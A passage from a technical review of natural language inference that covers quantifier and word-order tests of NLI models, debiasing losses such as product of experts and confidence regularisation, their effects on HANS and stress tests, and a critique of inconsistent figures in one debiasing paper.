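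The correct entailment direction of "few" is debatable for the noun. Suppose only two of ten students passed, and they are the only new students. "Few students passed" is true. "Few new students passed" is also true if "few" means a small number, but false if it means a small proportion, because all the new students passed. Yanaka and colleagues classify "few" as downward entailing in both positions, which fits the first meaning. Cui and colleagues define it as less than half, which makes it neither upward nor downward entailing for the noun. The debate does not affect the example about books, which changes the verb phrase.

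### How people judge the same pairs

One objection to MED is that people also find some downward inferences unnatural, so a model that rejects them may be reading as people do. The annotation figures seem to support this, since all three workers agreed with the calculated label on only 21.9% of the 15,339 pairs before filtering.

All three workers agreed with the label on 28% of the downward pairs and only 15% of the upward ones, so the figures do not show that people find downward inferences especially hard. The workers could also mark a pair as unnatural, which counted as disagreement, and many pairs were unnatural. In one, a worker asked to replace "Boston" in "Tom doesn't live in Boston" had written "yes".

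The filtering also removed the doubtful cases from the crowdsourced part of MED, leaving only pairs that all three workers had accepted and swapped versions of such pairs. BERT scored 21.2% on the downward inferences in this part, compared with 33.8% on those from the linguistics literature.

People also did well on a mixture of simple inferences, including MED pairs, in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023). The majority answer of three workers was right for 97.6% of 1,100 examples.

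The objection does apply, to some extent, to valid inferences that nobody would normally draw. "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but that would be a strange conclusion to draw. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that such oddness helps explain why downward inferences are rare in ordinary text. Their example is an upward inference, however, since "a dog or a cat" is more general than "a dog". It is more relevant to BERT's 4.2% on upward pairs with "or", some of which people might also reject.

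### Quantifier tests from 2022 to 2026

Early large language models also struggled with MED. Basmov and colleagues gave several of them 100 entailed and 100 neutral pairs from the dataset, without solved examples. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored well below 50% on the entailed pairs. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 70% on the entailed pairs but no more than 56% on the neutral ones. The March version scored 88% on the neutral pairs and less on the entailed ones. The two versions may differ mainly in how readily they answer "entailment", so a score on pairs with only one correct label is hard to interpret.

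Models trained to reason step by step did better on HELP, though not well. *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of logic tests that was later updated, reports scores of 46.0% for GPT-4, 62.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 63.7% for OpenAI's o1-mini. A program generated HELP's pairs, so faulty or unnatural items may account for some of the errors. These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

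MED and HELP cover the direction of inference, but quantifiers such as "most" and "two thirds" also require judgments about proportions. Their effect is easy to miss in standard NLI data because they are rare. Cui and colleagues found quantifiers in about 10% of hypotheses, and more than 90% of those quantifiers were "some", "all" or plain numbers. RoBERTa scored 85.5% on pairs with quantifiers, close to its overall 87.3%, but only 80.9% on pairs with "most" and 78.3% on pairs with "few".

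They therefore wrote a harder test, GQNLI. Starting from ten premises, they made 100 pairs that a RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI got wrong or was unsure about. They then swapped ordinary words, such as "dogs" for "cats", to produce 300 pairs. The best model they tested, a DeBERTa trained on several NLI datasets, scored 48.0%, where guessing would give 33%. It was right on 81.5% of the cases with "some", 54.9% of those with "all", and 28.6% of those with "between".

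These figures are rough because only 21 cases contain "between" and the 300 pairs are variants of 100. If we count only the 100 as independent, the uncertainty in the overall score is about ±10 points. The selection also favoured pairs that are hard for RoBERTa, and similar models probably share many of its weaknesses.

Still, one failure is hard to attribute to the choice of test items. The premise describes six children on a mountain, two thirds of them in red tops and one third in green. In the hypothesis, between 80% and 90% of the children are not wearing red tops. A version of DeBERTa correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, but changed its answer when "beige" replaced "red" and "cyan" replaced "green", even though the colours have no bearing on the proportion.

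The most recent results concern syllogisms, which combine two statements containing "all", "no" or "some". *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept 24 forms of argument. Traditional logic counts all 24 as valid, while modern logic accepts only 15. The other nine depend on whether "all" implies that the things described exist. Traditional logic allows the step from "All unicorns are hairy animals" to "Some unicorns are hairy animals". Modern logic does not, because it counts the first statement as true even if there are no unicorns.

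GPT-5 followed modern logic without error in both English and Chinese. By the same standard, GPT-4o scored 68% to 69% in English. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.0% on one half of the English set and 64.0% on the other. The halves differ in whether the things they describe exist, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have switched conventions between them rather than lost the ability to follow the argument.

The scores for traditional logic are less informative because every argument in the set is valid by that standard. A model that always answers "valid" would score 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one. The smallest Qwen model had exactly these two scores in English for arguments about existing and non-existent things, so its scores are no evidence that it reasoned. Because no argument in the set is invalid under both systems, GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it handles existence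 assumptions correctly but weaker evidence that it can spot other invalid arguments.

A competition called SemEval-2026 Task 11 tests whether models judge the form of a syllogism or the plausibility of its conclusion. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but the true conclusion makes it tempting to accept. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula:

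score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The content effect (CE) measures how much believability influences the answers. A CE of 1 lowers the score by about 41%. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reached about 95% accuracy on most parts of the task by having small language models translate the arguments into formal logic for a theorem prover.

The quantifiers that are hardest for newer models may differ from those that were hardest for older ones. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested vision-language models in several languages. "Many" was the hardest quantifier in every language, while "a few" was the easiest for instruction-tuned models. Logical complexity does not explain the difficulty, because "many" is no more complex than "most".

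### Word order

Word order matters in comparisons as well as with quantifiers, and *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tests this directly. In the table, the premise is "The woman is more cheerful than the man", and the two hypotheses in each row contain the same words. A bag-of-words model must give both the same label, so it cannot score above 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of InferSent, a recurrent network that scored 84.8% on SNLI.

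| Change | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or nouns swapped | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.4% |
| "Less" for "more" | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 50.4% |
| "Not" added | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 45.2% |

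InferSent mostly predicted entailment when the two sentences used the same words and contradiction when "less" or "not" appeared. Dasgupta and colleagues traced these patterns to SNLI. Among the 1,000 pairs with the highest word overlap, only 8.5% are contradictions. Contradictions make up 61% of the pairs with opposites such as "more" and "less", and 58% of those with a negation.

When the researchers trained the network from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, it got more than 99% of new comparisons right and kept its accuracy on SNLI. When they instead trained the finished model further on comparisons alone, it did equally well on comparisons, but its SNLI accuracy fell to 56%. The new comparisons followed the same sentence patterns as the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network learned anything about word order in other sentences.

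Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, found that such learning can be very narrow. They made two types of pair from SNLI premises. In one they swapped subject and object, as in "A dog chases a cat" and "A cat chases a dog". In the other they moved an adjective from one noun to another, as in "A young girl waves to a man" and "A girl waves to a young man". Seven leading models labelled at least 85% of the swaps and 55% of the moved adjectives as entailments. People labelled 84% of the swaps as contradictions and 88% of the moved adjectives as neutral.

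After training on swaps, one of the models, ESIM, scored 99.1% on swaps but only 6.5% on moved adjectives. After training on moved adjectives, it scored 99.6% on those and 1.0% on swaps. Each time, it had learned to label only the type of pair it was trained on.

This weakness barely affects standard test scores. Nie and colleagues shuffled the words of every training sentence and trained ESIM again. On normal SNLI sentences, its accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%.

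To find ordinary pairs for which words alone are not enough, they trained a simple classifier on the words in the premise, the words in the hypothesis, and pairs of words with one from each. They then gave every test item a score for how misleading its words are:

misleading score = the highest probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label

Items that scored at least 0.7 were kept. In one, the premise and hypothesis describe the same posture as "sitting" and "not standing", but the wording suggests a contradiction. The table compares accuracy on all items with accuracy on the misleading ones. Human accuracy is the rate at which a single annotator agreed with the final label.

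| | SNLI, all | SNLI, misleading | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| ESIM | 88.2% | 55.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8% | 45.5% | 73.7% | 41.1% |
| ESIM with its recurrent layers removed | 82.4% | 40.5% | 69.0% | 30.3% |
| Always the most common label | 33.8% | 43.3% | 35.5% | 35.2% |

ESIM made some use of word order, since it beat the versions with little or no access to it by 7 to 18 points on the misleading items. The drop from its overall score is harder to interpret, because choosing items that a classifier gets confidently wrong also picks out some with faulty labels. This is probably one reason human agreement falls on SNLI. A version of ESIM that follows the syntactic tree did about two points better on misleading SNLI items, but that difference could be due to chance.

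This method can also show that an item is easier than it looks. The pair "We can't not go to sleep" and "We have to go to sleep" seems to test double negation, but the word-based classifier labels it correctly, so a model that gets it right may have used the same word cues.

Pretrained encoders made similar mistakes. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple but Challenging*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on simple sentences joined by "and". From the premise "The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet", BERT and RoBERTa tended to infer that the apple is sweet, attaching "sweet" to the wrong noun. No model exceeded 35.4% accuracy on these pairs, all of which are neutral.

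Luo and colleagues also count it as an error when a model labels "The apple is expensive" and "The banana is expensive" as a contradiction. This is less clearly an error, because SNLI's workers assumed that both sentences describe the same scene, and a model trained on their labels may have learned to do the same. That assumption does not explain the mistake about the sweet apple.

Larger models are more reliable with word order, as GPT-4o's score on HANS suggests.

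### Several quantifiers in one sentence

Sentences with more than one quantifier require a model to track the quantifiers and the words they apply to. "No baker sells every red rock" entails "No baker sells every rock". Both "no" and "every" contribute a − to "red rock", so its polarity is +.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018) generated such sentences with a small grammar. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, and the subject and object both start with "every", "not every", "some" or "no". Adjectives, an adverb and "does not" are optional. The nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs come from lists of 100 words each. The grammar treats different words as logically unrelated, so being a baker neither implies nor rules out anything else. A theorem prover assigned the labels.

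After training on 500,000 sentence pairs, three neural networks scored about 96% overall on new pairs. But they scored between 27% and 36% on the new pairs that were neutral only because the two sentences contained different nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

For example, the networks predicted that the premise "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" entails the hypothesis "Every wild baker sells some rock". This prediction came from the shared form "every … some …" and the missing adverb in the hypothesis, since dropping an adverb usually gives a valid inference here. The networks missed the changes from "Swiss" to "wild" and from "rubs" to "sells".

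BERT ignored the quantifier "few", whereas these networks learned how the quantifiers work but did not keep track of the other words. A bag-of-words model scored 82% on the pairs that the networks got wrong, but only 70% overall.

Geiger and colleagues blame the design of the networks. Two of the three networks compress each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing premise and hypothesis, and doubling the length of the list did not help. The third could compare individual words across the two sentences, but its results varied widely between training runs and it never got more than 60% of the difficult pairs right. A tree-structured network that matched the sentences word by word from the start got 98% of them right. All of these networks are older than BERT, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of current designs.

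A stricter test is whether a model can handle combinations it has not seen in training. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020) trained networks on examples of every quantifier and every type of word replacement, but held back some pairings of the two. A model that has learned the direction of each quantifier and the effect of each replacement should be able to combine them.

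With the smallest training set, BERT scored about 75% on the new pairings, while two older networks did no better than chance. BERT reached 100% once the training data paired one upward and one downward quantifier with all the replacements. It had apparently learned which quantifiers behave alike and could generalize from one to the others.

All the models failed, however, when the held-back combinations involved a quantifier in an embedded clause, even if the training data contained similar quantifiers in the same place. BERT could pair a known quantifier with a new replacement, but it had not learned a general rule for combining the effects of two quantifiers.

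## How debiasing changes training and what it improves

Debiasing is training that discourages a model from using shortcuts. Most methods change the loss, the quantity that training reduces, but not the dataset or the network. They rely on a second model, the bias model, whose input is so limited that it can do little except use a shortcut. It might receive only the hypothesis, or only some measures of word overlap. If it labels a training pair correctly and confidently, a shortcut is probably enough to label that pair, and the main model learns less from it. After training, the researchers discard the bias model and test the main model alone.

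### Three ways to change the loss

For one training pair, let *p* be the main model's probabilities for the three labels, *b* the bias model's probabilities, and *y* the correct label. Ordinary training minimises −log *p_y*, which is small when the main model gives the correct label a high probability.

**Example reweighting** multiplies this loss by one minus the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label:

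L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y

**Product of experts (PoE)** multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the results to add up to 1, and calculates the loss from the combination:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), L = −log p̂_y

Training adjusts only the main model. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed this method for NLI at about the same time.

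**Confidence regularisation** comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. It has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary model, the teacher, on the full dataset, and record its probabilities *t* for every training pair.
2. Flatten these probabilities according to how well the bias model does on the pair: s_j = t_j^(1−b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1−b_y). If *b_y* is 0, nothing changes. If it is 1, every label gets one third.
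3. Train a new copy of the model to reproduce the flattened probabilities, with the loss L = −Σ_j s_j · log p_j.

The new model still learns the answers to easy pairs, but it learns to give them with less confidence.

### One pair under each method

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and a hypothesis-only bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model is untrained and gives each label a probability of one third.

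A training step raises the main model's score for the correct label and lowers its scores for the others. In ordinary training, the push on the correct label is 1 − *p_y*, which is 0.67 here whatever the label is. PoE replaces *p_y* with the combined probability *p̂_y*. Since the main model assigns equal probabilities to the labels, the combined probabilities equal the bias model's. The push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the pair is a contradiction and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it is an entailment.

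The table adds the other two methods. For confidence regularisation, it assumes that the teacher gives the correct label 0.95.

| Training | Push if the label is contradiction | Push if the label is entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reweighting | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PoE | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The contrast within a row matters more than the absolute sizes, which also depend on the training settings. Reweighting and PoE both push 4.5 times as hard on the entailment, but they treat the wrong labels differently. When entailment is correct, reweighting lowers contradiction and neutral by 0.3 each, while PoE lowers contradiction by 0.8 and neutral by 0.1. PoE therefore pushes mainly against the label the shortcut suggests.

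If the bias model's probabilities are accurate, ten pairs with such hypotheses include eight contradictions, one entailment and one neutral pair. Ordinary training gives a total push towards contradiction of 8 × 0.67 − 2 × 0.33, or about 4.7, so the model learns to predict contradiction from "not". Under PoE the total is 8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. Reweighting leaves 0.5, or about 1.4 if we rescale the weights to average 1, so it weakens this shortcut without removing it.

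The main model can reduce the PoE loss further only with information that separates the eight contradictions from the other two pairs. Some of that information is in the premise, but the loss does not determine how the model should use it.

He et al. describe two extremes. If the bias model has no useful information and gives each label a probability of one third, PoE is the same as ordinary training. If the bias model is certain and correct, the main model's gradient is zero. The main model therefore learns nothing when a cue reveals every label in the training data, and only different data can help.

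### Cues that rule out a label and cues that vary in reliability

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on versions of MultiNLI to which they had added artificial cues. In one version, they put a digit in front of every hypothesis. Each digit stood for a label but matched the correct one only 3% of the time, so a model could use it to rule out a label. In the test data, the digits were random.

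Accuracy on the test data was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with PoE. A model whose training data also had random digits scored 78.9%. Reweighting did little because the bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, which made the weights nearly equal. PoE also uses the low probability that the bias model gave the excluded label, so it could correct for the cue.

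The derivation of PoE assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption with a cue that was reliable in 80% of the pairs and random in the rest, and added a marker showing which pairs were which. On the random pairs, an unbiased model would give the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 33%, but the PoE model gave it 22.5%. It had learned to cancel the bias model's contribution when that contribution was likely to be wrong, which created a bias in the opposite direction.

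Their remedy, called learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much the bias model counts for each input *x*:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

This raised the figure from 22.5% to 34.5%. But the main model can set *g* to zero and learn the shortcut itself, which happened on some tasks. A variant adds a penalty that keeps the bias model influential. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test sets, so this variant's scores are probably too high.

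### Gains on HANS

HANS is the usual test for these methods because it contains pairs on which the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Clark and colleagues built a bias model from five measures of overlap, such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. The table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged over eight training runs. The two middle columns are also averaged over the three groups of HANS pairs.

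| Training | HANS | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 83.5% |
| PoE | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% | 84.3% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.1% | 96.1% | 36.2% | 84.0% |

Reweighting and PoE raised the overall score by 5 to 7 points, but much of the improvement on false hypotheses came with lower accuracy on true ones. After PoE training, BERT rejected more than a third of the true hypotheses, those that follow from the premise.

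Debiasing brought no net gain on one group, the pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. Ordinary BERT averaged 72.7% over the true and false hypotheses, reweighting also averaged 72.7%, and PoE averaged 67.5%. The debiased models predicted "entailment" less often but were no better at identifying who did what to whom.

With PoE, the average did rise in the other two groups, from 53.7% to 66.2% on hypotheses that repeat an unbroken run of the premise's words, and from 60.8% to 70.1% on those that repeat a whole clause. The debiased model was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones in both groups.

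Utama and colleagues found the same pattern with confidence regularisation. BERT's score rose from 72.4% to 73.3% on rearranged words, from 52.7% to 66.5% on unbroken runs and from 57.9% to 67.2% on clauses. Its overall HANS score rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI's development data stayed at 84.3%. PoE reached 69.2% on HANS in their experiments but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set.

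Most of the accuracy lost under PoE was on pairs that the bias model could solve, because the main model had received little training signal from them. When Utama and colleagues added the bias model back at test time, accuracy on MultiNLI recovered, but performance on HANS became poor again. Confidence regularisation avoids this loss because the model still learns from every pair. It also reduced the average gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy on MultiNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

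Training a copy of BERT on the teacher's probabilities without flattening them raised the HANS score to 64.4%, so about 3 points of the 8-point gain did not come from targeting the shortcut.

He and colleagues report much larger gains, though in F1 instead of accuracy. For false hypotheses, ordinary BERT scored 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9 on the three groups. After PoE with a bias model built from overlap, negation and length features, it scored 70.9, 41.2 and 61.0, and the scores for true hypotheses also rose.

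Removing the overlap shortcut may not explain all of this. A hypothesis-only bias model cannot measure overlap, yet PoE with that bias model raised the score on rearranged words from 7.8 to 79.8, more than the bias model designed for overlap did. One possible reason is that the debiased BERT trained for eight passes through the data instead of four. Another is chance, since BERT's scores on such pairs vary widely between training runs, and He and colleagues give only one score for each model.

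They also tried deleting every pair that the bias model got right. When the bias model used the overlap features, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On HANS, BERT did badly on the true hypotheses, with F1 scores between 4.7 and 10.0, because the deletion had made high overlap a sign of non-entailment.

### Gains on pairs without hypothesis cues

Debiasing against hypothesis-only cues has smaller effects. On the hard part of MultiNLI, made up of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, Utama and colleagues measured an accuracy of 76.8% for ordinary BERT, 78.3% with confidence regularisation and 79.8% with PoE.

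It is also possible to remove the cues from the data and train in the ordinary way. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measured how far each feature's labels depart from an even split:

z = (share of the label among pairs with the feature − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n )

Here *n* is the number of pairs with the feature. For "nobody is", which appears in 1,784 contradictions in SNLI, *z* is about 60. *z* would rarely exceed 2 if there were no association.

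Wu and colleagues trained a language model to write new NLI pairs, then filtered out pairs containing the features with the highest values. An ordinary generator had learned so many of SNLI's cues that the filter would have removed about 85% of its output, so they also trained the generator to avoid those cues.

BERT scored 82.8% on the hard part of SNLI after training on their best dataset for this purpose, compared with 80.3% after training on the original data. PoE reached 82.2%. On the full test set, the new data lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.1%, while PoE lowered it only to 90.1%.

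### Uneven results on the stress tests

The negation and word overlap stress tests also involve cues that debiasing targets, but the gains there are smaller and less consistent than on HANS. The table gives the F1 scores that He and colleagues reported for BERT on each label.

| Bias model used in PoE | Negation test: entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Overlap test: entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
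|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.4 | 81.1 | 56.5 | 19.2 | 83.3 | 59.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 7.3 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 27.5 | 81.1 | 59.1 |
| Words without their order | 17.9 | 81.7 | 55.5 | 18.3 | 80.0 | 56.6 |
| Overlap, negation and length features | 4.3 | 80.6 | 55.5 | 15.0 | 81.9 | 57.4 |

The best score for entailment on the negation test is only 17.9. The bias model in the last row has an explicit feature for "not" and several for overlap, yet it produced the smallest gain on the negation test and a loss on the overlap test.

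He and colleagues suggest that the appended phrases affect models through something other than the targeted cues. This fits the false neutrals that Naik and colleagues found on the negation test. Weakening the link between "not" and contradiction does little to correct such errors.

The weaker networks' gains came with larger losses. With the bias model that ignores word order, ESIM's F1 score on the negation test rose from 12.0 to 32.7 for entailment but fell from 72.7 to 62.3 for contradiction. That bias model has access to all the words in both sentences, so it can solve some pairs by legitimate methods, and PoE then discourages the main model from learning those methods as well.

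Debiasing raised BERT's score on the antonym test from 66.0 to about 75 or 76, but did not clearly improve its score on the length test. He et al. did not run the number test.

Debiasing against one shortcut can make another worse. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) collected entailed MultiNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, for which treating negation as a sign of contradiction gives the wrong answer. Ordinary BERT got 78.5% of them right. They debiased BERT with two weak bias models, one trained on only 2,000 examples and the other a very small network. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.0% to between 67% and 68%, but accuracy on the negation pairs fell to 74.8% and 72.4%.

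Meissner and colleagues instead used a hypothesis-only bias model to choose which weights to switch off in an already trained BERT, and the resulting model scored 79.0% on the negation pairs. Its HANS score was 64.3%, almost the same as the 64.2% they got by switching off weights without any debiasing. The choice of bias model therefore largely determined which of the two test scores improved.

### Several shortcuts at once

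Since a dataset contains many shortcuts, an obvious next step is to combine several bias models. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) extended PoE in this way. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested how well such combinations work with three bias models: one for word overlap, one that receives only the hypothesis, and one for sentence length.

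They combined them in three ways.

- Multiply the three reweighting factors, so that each pair's weight is the product of the three values of 1 − *b_y*.
- Add all three bias models to one PoE: p̂ = softmax(log p + Σ_j log b_j).
- Train three main models by reweighting, one against each shortcut, and combine their predictions at test time.

The table shows the scores of BERT trained on MultiNLI. The three columns for single shortcuts use reweighting.

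| Test | No debiasing | Overlap only | Hypothesis only | Length only | Multiplied weights | One PoE | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| MultiNLI pairs with misleading word patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Length stress test | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Average of four other NLI datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
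| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Debiasing against overlap improved results on HANS but worsened them on pairs with misleading word patterns. Debiasing against length lowered the HANS score by 7 points. Both ways of training a single model against all three shortcuts made it do worse on HANS than it did with no debiasing.

A likely reason is that the multiplied weights become very small. If all three bias models give the correct label a probability of 0.8, the multiplied weight is 0.2³ = 0.008, and the pair nearly disappears from the training data. Similarly, a joint PoE counts a cue twice when two bias models respond to it. If both models give the three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined probability of the first label is 0.97. When that label is correct, the training signal falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

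Combining three separately trained models worked best. It raised the HANS score by almost 9 points but made practically no difference on the four other datasets. However, ensembles often do better than single models even without debiasing, and Liu and colleagues do not compare this one with an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs.

All these methods require someone to identify the shortcuts first. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) replaced the hand-built bias model with a copy of BERT trained in three passes over 2,000 MultiNLI pairs. They had found that BERT picks up simple cues early in training, so a copy that has seen little data should rely mostly on those cues.

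With this bias model, PoE raised BERT's HANS score from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly above the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues had achieved with their overlap features. However, it also lowered MultiNLI accuracy more, from 84.5% to 80.7%. The undertrained copy labels 60% to 70% of unseen training pairs correctly, and PoE reduces what the main model learns from every pair the copy labels correctly with high confidence, including any it labels without using a shortcut.

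To recover some of the lost accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the bias model's influence during training. This raised MultiNLI accuracy by 1.2 points but reduced the HANS score to 66.8%. In a related task, identifying questions with the same meaning, they reduced the influence to zero by the end of training, and the main model returned to about the same performance as without debiasing. It had evidently not learned a better method that it would keep once the shortcut became useful again.

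*Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that adding even a large amount of training data that contradicts the shortcuts did not fully remove the effects of negation words and overlap.

Changing the loss is often impossible with newer language models, because companies that offer fine-tuning of closed models do not allow it. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) instead changes which training examples are selected. It also finds that recent language models perform much better than encoders when test data differ from training data, although fine-tuning them on one NLI dataset still lowers their accuracy on others.

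### Negation and numbers after debiasing

Mathew concludes from an experiment with SNLI and ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters, that debiasing leaves negation, numbers and the composition of meaning unsolved. Debiasing barely changed accuracy, from 89.3% to 89.1%. Agreement with a hypothesis-only bias model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, and accuracy on 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap rose from 78.9% to 82.7%.

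Mathew calls the method product of experts, but it does not multiply the two models' probabilities. It is a form of reweighting, with the weight

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where *c* is the bias model's highest probability for any label and *ε* is a small constant. The weights are then divided by their average.

Mathew's formula, unlike the reweighting formula of Clark and colleagues, does not depend on the correct label. In the earlier example, the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8, so *c* is 0.8 and the weight is about 1.4 before scaling, whether the pair is a contradiction or an entailment. Clark and colleagues' formula would give a weight of 0.2 for a contradiction and 0.9 for an entailment. Mathew's method therefore also reduces the influence of pairs on which the bias model is confident and wrong, which are the most useful counterexamples to the shortcut.

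The weights printed in the paper do not match the formula. A pair with a confidence of 0.38 has a weight of 2.74, and one with a confidence of 0.91 has a weight of 0.27, a tenfold difference. The formula gives a ratio of 3.7, and dividing the weights by their average does not change this ratio. With three labels, the confidence *c* is always between one third and 1, so no two weights can differ by a factor of more than 5.2.

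The paper also reports the bias model's accuracy inconsistently, as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. If the bias model were right on 57.7% of the test pairs and the debiased model on 89.1%, they would both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8%. The reported agreement is 45.0%, so the comparison probably used the bias model with 45.8% accuracy.

A bias model with 45.8% accuracy misses many of SNLI's cues, given that Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with a simple classifier. Even a perfect model would agree with the bias model on 45.8% of the pairs, because the bias model is right that often. The drop in agreement to 45.0% may mean that the main model relies less on the cues the bias model found, but it is little evidence about the cues the bias model missed.

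The gain on negation is also uncertain. It is about six pairs out of 150, and the uncertainty in the difference is about ±9 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The score of 78.9% cannot be exact, since 118 correct answers would give 78.7% and 119 would give 79.3%. A model that takes high overlap as a sign of entailment would also get many of the pairs right, because 89 of the 150 are entailments.

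Mathew names 1.5 as the best exponent, but the figure comparing exponents is labelled "simulated", so it does not support that choice. The paper also describes behavioural tests of negation, paraphrase, word overlap and numbers, with 200 to 500 items each. It reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points across the categories, which could be due to chance in sets of that size. It gives no separate scores for the four tests, so readers cannot tell how badly either model did on numbers.

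## Why removing a shortcut does not supply the skill

Mathew reports that negation and numbers remain difficult after debiasing. There are several possible reasons. The training data may contain too few examples of the skill, or the correct answer may depend on the same words that debiasing targets. The model may also switch to another shortcut, or the task may be too hard for it even when no shortcut is left. The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. In one experiment, debiasing did improve a skill.

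### Too few examples to reweight

Debiasing methods that change the loss affect how much a model learns from each training pair, but they don't add pairs. This is a problem for downward inferences, because the 77 that Yanaka and colleagues found make up only about one in 5,100 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs.

Suppose we want these 77 pairs to supply a tenth of the training signal. If every other pair has a weight of 1, the weight *w* that they need follows from

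77w / (77w + 392,625) = 0.1

The solution is about 570, which example reweighting cannot get near because its weight, 1 − *b_y*, is never more than 1. The 77 pairs could count 570 times as much as the others only if the others had an average weight below 0.002, which would require the bias model to give their correct labels an average probability above 99.8%. Real bias models are much weaker. The hypothesis-only model that Liu and colleagues used when comparing debiasing methods was right on 60.4% of MultiNLI's development pairs. If the average weight is around 0.5, reweighting can at most double the share of the 77 pairs, from 0.02% to 0.04%.

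Setting the weight to 570 by hand would not help much either, because a network can memorise 77 pairs, and they cover few combinations of quantifiers, nouns and sentence structures.

However, a few hundred examples can be enough for a simpler pattern. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 MultiNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably under a stricter definition. After long training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS and a large RoBERTa scored 77.1%. A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

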